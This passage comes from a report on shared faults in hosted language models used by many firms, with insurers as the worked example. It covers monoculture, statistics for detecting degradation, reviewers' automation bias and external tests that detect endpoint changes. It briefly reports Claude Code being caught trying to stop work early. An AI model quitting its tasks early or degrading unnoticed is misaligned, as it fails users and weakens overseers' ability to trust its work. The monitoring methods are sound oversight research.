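A stress scenario starts from a particular fault, so the designer can use the map to count the insurers that the fault would reach. In the invented map below, all 200 insurers use the same model, but they access it by four routes.

| Route | Insurers | Serving fault on the provider's own API | Model update behind an alias | Bad instruction in the claims software |
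| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, using an alias | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Direct, using a pinned version | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud platform, pinned version | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims software that calls the provider's API with a pinned version | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total affected | 200 | 150 | 40 | 80 |

At 20 extra mistakes per insurer a day, the serving fault adds 3,000 wrong decisions a day, the update 800 and the bad instruction 1,600, all below the original 4,000. These figures assume that none of the three faults affects the 50 insurers on the cloud platform. That assumption is convenient but not absurd, since exposure differed greatly between platforms in Anthropic's 2025 incident. A fault in the cloud platform itself would affect only those 50 insurers.

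The estimate for a pinned version stays at zero only until the provider retires that version. A designer who wants a larger event without inventing a new kind of fault can set the scenario in the month when all 160 insurers that pinned the version have to switch to another.

A count of affected insurers also needs a definition of "affected". If requests were misrouted at random at Anthropic's 0.8% rate, almost every insurer would have some misrouted, but each would see fewer than eight extra mistakes a day on average. The count would then include nearly all insurers even though there was very little harm. Setting a threshold, such as ten extra mistakes a day, prevents this overcount.

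The overlap shrinks further when deployers use the model for different tasks. GPT-4's 2023 update helped some tasks and hurt others, so two deployers that received it on the same day could have seen opposite effects. The 200 insurers all sort claims, which makes them more alike than a real provider's customers. An estimate for a mixed group should count only deployers whose task resembles the one the fault damages.

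Differences between deployers' prompts may limit the number of users hit at once less than hoped. They can matter a great deal when a fault affects one instruction, as when GPT-4 stopped following the request to think step by step. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which changing the prompt and the randomness settings did not make a single model's output more varied. Without measurements from deployers, a cautious designer would not lower the estimate because prompts differ.

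The error rates of insurers that escape a fault can also serve as a comparison. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members noted that correlated errors may spread slowly and become apparent only when someone compares firms. With the map above, a regulator could compare the error rates of the 150 insurers on the provider's own API with those of the 50 on the cloud platform.

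### Worse together, or wrong about the same person

A fault can worsen claims handling at 150 insurers in the same week without failing any customer twice, because each insurer handles different claims. But a person who deals with several insurers can be failed more than once. Suppose 10,000 people who qualify for home insurance each apply to three companies, and each company wrongly refuses 4% of them in normal times and 6% during a fault.

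| | Normal | During the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals in total | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| People all three refuse, if the companies' mistakes are unrelated | about 1 | about 2 |
| People all three refuse, if their mistakes are identical | 400 | 600 |

In both cases, the companies degrade together and make the same number of mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, almost everyone can get cover from another company, but if they are identical, the fault adds 200 people to the 400 who have no cover even when the model is working normally.

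Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the overall result can get worse when companies all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative available to each company. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the reason as correlated errors across the companies.

A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. Two employers use the same algorithm to rank two good candidates and one poor one, and each hires one person. The algorithm always ranks a good candidate first, but 20% of the time it ranks the poor one second. The first employer hires the top candidate and the second hires the next on the list, so the second employer gets the poor candidate in those 20% of cases.

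Suppose instead that each employer has its own recruiter, who makes the same kind of mistake in 30% of cases. The second employer gets the poor candidate only if its recruiter makes the mistake and the first employer has already taken that recruiter's favourite. The chance of both is 30% × ½, or 15%. The recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm, but the employers do better overall because a second opinion corrects some of the mistakes. Insurers do not compete for claims in this way, so the result applies to them only when they choose among the same applicants.

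Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the term *outcome homogenization* for cases in which the same individuals get the same result from separately deployed models. They hypothesized that decision-makers who share components, such as a model or its training data, produce more of it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites their work as support for that hypothesis. It also cites research on *model multiplicity*, which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Two insurers using different models, each with a 6% error rate, could therefore be failing largely different customers.

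### How often different models make the same mistakes

A sector that used language models from several companies would have little to fear from identical mistakes if the models' errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues used three datasets to test whether they are. In the first two, taken from public leaderboards, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions (HuggingFace) and 71 models answered 14,042 (Helm). In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

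For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing at random would agree on 33% of these questions, but the actual average was 60%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

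Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An insurer that switched from one leading model to another would therefore probably still get many of the same errors.

An exposure map based on company names can miss models that share errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

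The team then simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model for the same job description, they would interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. Using different models therefore prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

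In a second simulation, 30 employers each had one job to fill from a shared pool of 60 applicants. Half of the applicants went without a job whichever models the employers used, so a shared model changed which applicants missed out but not how many. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, because they were less likely to hire the best applicants. They did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models. Applicants who found a job did better under a single model, since those it favoured had several offers to choose from.

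This offsetting effect is one reason to take the sceptics seriously. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and warns against relying on the comparison with farming. But the offset in the job market depends on employers having vacancies to fill. An insurer that wrongly refers an honest claim to its fraud team doesn't have to pay someone else instead.

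Other measurements need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just because the outcomes were the same. The CV ratings have a milder version of this problem, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human score from each model's rating.

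*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that "too much" agreement depends on how much one would expect from unrelated models. Difficult questions alone can raise agreement. Suppose two unrelated models, each with the earlier error rates of 3% on routine claims and 13% on complex ones, judged the same 10,000 claims, a tenth of them complex. Their overall error rate of 4% would predict 16 shared errors, but the true expectation is 25, because both models err more often on the complex claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure, since some wrong answers are closer to right than others and any good model would be more likely to choose them.

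Similarity can also be superficial or short-lived. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied programmers in online data-science contests and found that AI assistants seemed to standardise their coding style while their approaches to the problem stayed varied. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the models made extremely similar choices on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings all responded to those choices, and how long the similarity lasted depended on the market's institutions. Insurers might see a comparable correction if a large number of identical referrals filled their fraud teams' queues.

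None of these correlations can be used as *r* in the variance formula. They describe mistakes that working models make on the same question, whereas *r* describes whether the model gets worse for two deployers in the same month. Two insurers with different providers could have a low *r* and still refuse the same people. If a serving fault damages requests at random, insurers that share a provider could have a high *r* even though the fault affects different people at each one.

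An update that introduces a bias is the fault most likely to produce both problems. Suppose, as in the earlier bias example, that all the additional mistakes fall on the tenth of applicants who write in a second language, and each insurer wrongly refuses 24% of them. Even if the three insurers' mistakes within each group are unrelated, all three wrongly refuse the same 14 or so people, compared with about two when the same number of mistakes is spread evenly across all applicants. Nearly all of the 14 belong to the group that the update disadvantages.

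## Estimating how long the loss stays unnoticed

An insurer needs audited cases to find out whether its model has become worse. Suppose each of the 200 insurers picks 20 of its 1,000 daily claims at random, and an adjuster works out which pile each one belonged in. The adjuster finds an average of 0.8 mistakes a day at the normal error rate of 4%, and 1.2 at the 6% rate during the fault. That difference is too small to see in one day's results, so the time to detection depends on how quickly audited cases accumulate.

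### How many audited cases a rise takes

The insurer has to choose how many mistakes will set off an alarm. A lower limit catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms by chance. A common compromise is a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance when the error rate has risen.

Let *p*₀ be the normal error rate, *p*₁ the rate during the fault, and *n* the number of audited cases. The share of mistakes among *n* cases varies around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To keep false alarms at 5%, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above *p*₀. For an 80% chance of detection, *p*₁ has to be 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the limit. The gap between the two rates must cover both distances, which gives

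*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a rise from 4% to 6%, the numerator is 0.522. Dividing it by 0.02 and squaring the result gives about 680 cases, or 34 days at 20 a day. In those cases, the insurer expects 27 mistakes if nothing has changed and 41 if the fault is real. The alarm goes off at about 36.

The formula applies only if the insurer knows its normal error rate. If it must also estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 1,470 cases from before the fault and another 1,470 from during it, and each sample takes 73 days to collect. An insurer that starts auditing only once it suspects a fault has no earlier sample to compare with.

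### Pooling audits across insurers

Together the 200 insurers audit 4,000 claims a day. If they pooled their results, they would have 680 cases in about a sixth of a day.

This assumes that the fault raises every insurer's error rate by the same two points. If a model update reached only the 40 insurers that use an alias, the pooled rate would rise from 4% to 4.4%, and detecting that would take about 15,300 cases, or nearly four days. Those 40 insurers could detect the fault in less than a day by pooling only with each other, because the error rate across their 800 daily cases would rise by the full two points. A regulator that knows which route each insurer uses could therefore test each route separately as well as the whole sector.

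The insurers would also need to agree on what counts as a mistake. Their normal error rates probably differ, so the test should compare each insurer's error rate with its own past rate.

### Faults that hide in the average

If only 16% of requests go to a faulty server and the error rate on those requests rises by two points, the overall rate rises from 4% to 4.32%. Detecting that rise takes about 23,800 audited cases under the formula, which a single insurer would need more than three years to collect. Halving the size of a rise roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula squares the gap between the rates.

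A weaker fault does less harm each day, but it can do more in total if it goes unnoticed until an audit. The full fault adds about 680 mistakes at each insurer in 34 days. The partial fault adds 3.2 a day, which comes to about 3,800 after three years and three months.

Bias can leave the average error rate unchanged. In the earlier example, the error rate rose to 13% for the tenth of claimants who write in a second language and fell to 3% for everyone else, so the overall rate stayed at 4%. However many cases the insurer audits, it will not detect the change unless it looks at that group separately.

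Within the group, the rise is large and easy to detect. An exact calculation shows that detecting it takes about 50 cases from the group, with an alarm at five mistakes. The formula gives 46, but it is too rough for numbers this small. A random daily audit of 20 claims includes only two from the group, so reaching 50 takes 25 days. If the insurer drew half its audits from the group, it would take five days.

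| Fault | Change in the rate tested | Audited cases needed | One insurer | 200 insurers pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two extra points on every request | 4% to 6% | 680 | 34 days | Under a day |
| Two extra points on 16% of requests | 4% to 4.32% | 23,800 | 3.3 years | 6 days |
| Two extra points on 0.8% of requests | 4% to 4.016% | 9.3 million | Over 1,000 years | 6.4 years |
| Bias against one group, all claims tested together | 4% to 4% | No number is enough | Never | Never |
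| Bias against one group, that group tested separately | 4% to 13% | 50 | 25 days | Under a day |

The last row assumes that the insurer has already thought of the right group and records who belongs to it. An insurer that tests ten groups separately has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in each round (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### When the right answer arrives late

The example so far assumes that the adjuster supplies the correct answer on the same day. Sometimes the answer is known only later, as when an investigation establishes whether a claim was fraudulent. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), banks can assume they know about most card fraud within several days, but outcomes for insurance claims take months to years. If answers arrive 30 days late, an insurer that needs 34 days of cases detects the fault after 64 days.

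*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated this delay for a model that predicts mental-health outcomes. Its alarm went off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, it went off several steps later, and when they arrived a month late, it never went off. The last result is partly due to the simulation's length, since it ran for 20 steps and a month's delay took up 18 of them. Checks on the most important inputs also detected no change, so watching the incoming data would not have helped.

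Some monitoring software estimates accuracy without waiting for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes one method, confidence-based performance estimation, which uses the model's own confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, the method estimates that about 90 are right. This works only while the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a fault could distort the confidence as well as reduce the accuracy. An adjuster's same-day opinion is usually a better substitute for the outcome, although it can also be wrong.

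### False alarms and the CUSUM chart

An insurer that starts a new round of 680 cases every 34 days completes almost 11 rounds a year. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the insurer has more than a 40% chance of at least one false alarm during a year in which nothing goes wrong. Checking the unfinished round every morning increases the chance further, because each check is another opportunity for the result to cross the limit by chance.

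When 200 insurers across the sector each test at the 5% significance level, they produce ten false alarms a round on average. In a normal month, ten insurers might therefore report a nonexistent fault to the provider in good faith, with statistical evidence to support it. If a real fault affected only a few insurers, their reports would look much the same.

A regulator could detect the two-point fault within a week by asking each insurer only whether its alarm had gone off, without seeing any claims. After five days, each insurer has audited 100 claims and could set its alarm at eight mistakes. About ten of the 200 insurers would reach that limit by chance, but about 50 would during the fault.

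A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) avoids separate rounds by keeping a running total. The total starts at zero and changes after each audited case:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

Here *S*ₜ is the total after case *t*, and *w*ₜ is the score for that case. The score is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the model was wrong and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it was right. For a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%, a mistake adds 0.405 and a correct decision subtracts 0.021, so about 19 correct decisions cancel one mistake. The total tends to climb when the model is wrong in more than about one in 20 cases. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of correct decisions can't hide a later fault.

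The insurer chooses the total at which the alarm goes off. If that total is 4 and the insurer audits 20 cases a day, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about once in 700 days and an average delay of about 35 days in detecting the two-point fault. Auditing in separate rounds of 680 cases gives nearly the same rate of false alarms but takes about 43 days on average to detect the fault, about a week longer than the chart. It takes longer because a fault can begin in the middle of a round and each full round has a 20% chance of missing it.

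Comparisons like this are fair only if the detectors have equal false alarm rates. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors for the point in a text where a model starts making things up, after adjusting them to the same average interval between false alarms. Accumulating evidence with a CUSUM, instead of judging each token separately, shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens, also a real but modest gain.

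A CUSUM can also track differences between groups. *KAISEN* (2026) applied one to a measure of how unequally a clinical model's errors fall on different patients, and describes the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a CUSUM monitored 21 combinations of model and dataset for unfairness. Nine already exceeded the usual limit of 0.1 at deployment, and the CUSUM flagged them almost immediately. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into a simulated deterioration and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, unfairness rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13, but not for long enough to trigger the alarm. The simulation set the size of each deterioration, so these counts don't indicate how often real monitors fail.

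### Whether reviewers notice

Experiments give little support for many deployers' expectation that the people who work with a model will notice when it gets worse, especially when nobody tells those people which answers were right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Students who had learned the correct answer after each question adopted the reliable assistant's view 95% of the time and the unreliable one's 61%. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

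Those two results came from separate experiments, so the team ran another that randomly assigned which students received feedback. The last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. An assistant with a record of being wrong still changed the minds of 21% of students who had received feedback and 48% of those who had not.

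Claims adjusters know their work better than these students knew physics puzzles, and a claims model isn't designed to win arguments. Knowledge helped the students somewhat. On the opening question, which was always one they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But the students faced an assistant that was wrong every time, while an adjuster would have to notice two more mistakes in every hundred claims.

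Even a collapse in quality can be hard to work around. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. After 20 moves, the share of good advice dropped from 80% to 20%. The share of people's moves that were good fell from about 70% to 21% over the next five moves, then recovered to 33% over the five after that. Their unaided choices had not become worse.

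Expertise only partly protects people from *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

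How long the loss stays unnoticed also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying the task's rules. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make them more careful afterwards, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. Reviewers reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure for each one.

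Sorting a claim mostly means applying rules. If the insurer's auditors see the model's answer first and catch only 31% of its mistakes, the error rate they measure will rise from 1.24% to 1.86% instead of from 4% to 6%. The formula then requires about 2,280 cases, which takes 114 days instead of 34.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sorting the claim before they see the model's answer. Two experiments in which people made their own judgement first found smaller effects. In one that Liu reanalysed, the share of correct judgements by people with dermatology experience fell from 51% to 44% after misleading advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public switched to an AI's wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that judging first made the effects smaller.

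Reviewers are a particularly weak check on bias. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI that favoured some races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias without suggestions, but followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. If an insurer asked its adjusters whether the model was treating second-language claimants fairly, the adjusters could have absorbed the same bias.

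People notice that AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about errors said they had seen some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Among those who had noticed errors, the average estimate of how often the AI was wrong was 24.4% in the warned group and 20.5% in the other, with a standard deviation of about 15 points or more in each group. Estimates that vary this much cannot reveal a two-point rise in the error rate.

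In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily identified faulty code when it failed a visible check, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining confident in their work. *CRiDiT* (2026) recorded 25 occasions on which an AI system got worse during use, and the paper's measure of the human response did not change in 16 of them.

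### What complaints can establish

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public AI failures and found that 53% were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj assembled the list, and it cannot include failures that nobody discovered, so the true share could be very different.

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code in spring 2026 drew on an audit of 6,852 session files, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits to Stella Laurenzo. The developer benvanik (2026) gives a full text with the same figures in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude wrote it from the developer's own logs.

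The analysis relied on counts of the model's behaviour because there were no correct answers to compare with. The model read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. User interruptions, which suggest that the model was making visible mistakes, rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand actions.

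Anthropic later confirmed three faults, and InfoQ considers the symptoms in the audit a close match. Willison (2026) also concluded that the wider complaints reflected real problems. But the decline in the logs began in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first change that Anthropic confirmed. The developer also went from running at most three simultaneous sessions to sometimes running ten or more in early March, so the work itself was changing.

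The cause of the decline is also disputed. The analysis linked it to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned.

Some of the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. A script that caught the model trying to stop work early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the developer had written it in response to that behaviour. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, so an alarm based on January's figures would have gone off while the developer was still happy with the results.

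An insurer could collect similar signals, such as how often adjusters overrule the model or reopen a claim. These are most useful for deciding when to audit more cases. Specific evidence also helps the provider more than a general impression does. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples made its fixes possible.

Other complaints are never traced to a measured cause. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a November poll of Android Authority's readers that drew more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it had not, and 14.6% were unsure. The readers chose whether to vote, and the website had already run a discussion about Gemini getting "dumber". The article includes no test of Gemini's answers and identifies no fault.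 The readers may be right, as Claude Code's users were, but a deployer could not use the poll to date a decline or estimate its size.

Insurers may not get even this much warning. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who found quality drops obvious in interactive use but wrote that "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream." When a claims model sends its decisions straight to payment software, there is no user to notice the drop and complain.

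### Choosing a time to detection

An insurer that audits 20 claims a day without showing auditors the model's answers should expect to take five or six weeks to notice a fault that affects every request. If correct answers arrive a month late, the estimate rises to nine or ten weeks. If auditors see the model's answers first, it could plausibly take four months. Tests sent directly to the endpoint could shorten all of these times.

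The ten-day fault in the original example would usually end before a single insurer detected it through audits. By the tenth day, the insurer has audited 200 claims. If it raises an alarm at 14 mistakes, a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%, it has about a 32% chance of noticing the fault by then.

The insurer might then learn of the fault only from the provider. Anthropic gave public notice of its 2025 faults 35 days after the first one began, and fully explained the Claude Code faults 50 days after the first change. Users complained loudly about both sets of faults. The audit calculation and a published case therefore support assuming five weeks, but a designer should repeat the exercise with a longer time for a model whose users rarely see its mistakes.

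## Testing the hosted model from outside for changes

An insurer can send its own test requests to the endpoint every day, or even every hour, and compare the replies with earlier ones. These tests can reveal a fault on the provider's side much faster than five or six weeks of audits, but they can't reveal a change in the claims themselves, such as a new court ruling.

### Known answers or changed output

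One kind of test uses a fixed set of old claims. The insurer already knows which pile each one belonged in, so the model can sort them again every week without taking up an adjuster's time.

Testing the model on the same claims each time removes the chance variation from drawing new ones. Suppose that in every 100 claims, a fault makes the model missort three it used to get right and correctly sort one it used to get wrong. The insurer then needs about 620 old claims for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in errors, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

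That figure assumes that an unchanged model always repeats its answers, which hosted models don't. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues, in their study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often the same version gave different answers to a repeated question. At the higher rate, the insurer would need about 1,700 claims, still less than two days' normal traffic.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing on the insurer's own claims. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared open models with compressed copies, which store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. The larger of two Llama 3 models scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the compressed copy scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%.

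The other kind of test needs no correct answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different replies. The model's *output distribution* for that prompt is the set of possible replies and the probability of each. If the distribution changes, something about the model or its serving layer has changed. The prompt doesn't have to be about insurance, and the test can be very cheap, but it can't show whether the new output is worse.

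### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of replies from an endpoint with a reference sample. If the developer has published the model's weights, the tester can generate the reference by running the model. With a closed model, the reference has to come from the endpoint's earlier replies.

For any two replies to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

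MMD = (average *k* within sample 1) + (average *k* within sample 2) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples)

If the endpoint still matches the reference, replies from different samples resemble each other about as much as replies from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. A result too large to be due to chance means the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With an average of ten replies per passage, their test detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) in a median of 77.4% of attempts. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and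 colleagues disclose this and state that no company saw the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues had less success with the method. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression in fewer than 20% of attempts, even when every reply came from the compressed copy. They also found that different serving software can produce large differences between two copies of the same model. An insurer that reaches a model through Bedrock therefore should not use the provider's own API as its reference.

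*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples evaluated and does not certify the endpoint. In Gao and colleagues' audit, some endpoints passed with the Wikipedia passages and failed with programming or chat prompts. An insurer should therefore include some claims among its test prompts.

### Log-probability tracking

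Comparing whole replies takes thousands of tokens per test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce this to one token per request by using the probabilities behind it:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69. Providers that offer this feature typically return between 5 and 20 values.
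2. The tester repeats the request, because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Other customers' requests affect the calculation, and successive requests may go to different chips. The laboratory tests used ten requests from each period.
3. A token may appear in the list for one request and not for another. The tester fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that request's list.
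4. For each token *i*, the tester averages the log probability over the earlier requests (*a*ᵢ) and over the later ones (*b*ᵢ).
5. The distance between the two periods is the average absolute difference over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
6. A *permutation test* shows whether *S* could be due to chance. The tester pools the requests, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates *S*, many times over. The share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If it is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

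Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.4 and −2.6 in the first period and −0.6, −1.2 and −2.9 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.004.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 algebra questions. The accuracy figure below is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

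| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), but the difference in cost is clear. It was also far more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing reliably detected removal only when about half of the weights were gone. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model very little.

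The main limitation is access. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and Vertex AI offered log probabilities in March 2025, but Anthropic and Bedrock did not. Access can also get worse. In September 2025, OpenAI made each test more expensive by requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

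Reading only the first token can also miss some changes. If a provider shortened replies by adjusting when the model stops, the first token could stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare.

### Prompts with two tied answers

A later method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses only the output token. It depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens have scores that differ by *d*, and no other token is close, the model picks the higher one with probability

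1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. When the scores are tied, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose an update then moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the higher token's share rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of requests to detect. At 0.01 it rises to 99%. A tied prompt, which the paper calls a *border input*, therefore makes a tiny change in the model visible in a few replies.

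To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations in the calculation make them common enough. The tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later sends each one three more times to see whether the mix has changed. If the model hasn't changed, a perfectly tied prompt gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, and all five do so only about once in 1,000 tests.

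On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may not hold for the expensive models that a large insurer might use. If a model reasons before it answers, the method works only when the start of the reasoning is visible. It failed on two endpoints that hid this part, and it would fail on others like them unless the deployer could switch reasoning off.

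### How often endpoints change

Both methods are cheap enough to run on many endpoints at once, and they provide the best available figures on how often hosted models change. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints at ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. The endpoints' monitoring periods total 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

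The rate of change varied widely between providers. Fireworks, which hosts open models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. Because that record is short, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, which may seem surprising, since anyone can download their weights and check what they are supposed to do.

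The count probably misses many small changes because, to avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each day's results with the previous day's and recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. On the other hand, two of the 37 changes also appeared on paid versions of the same free endpoints, and another probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text.

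No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

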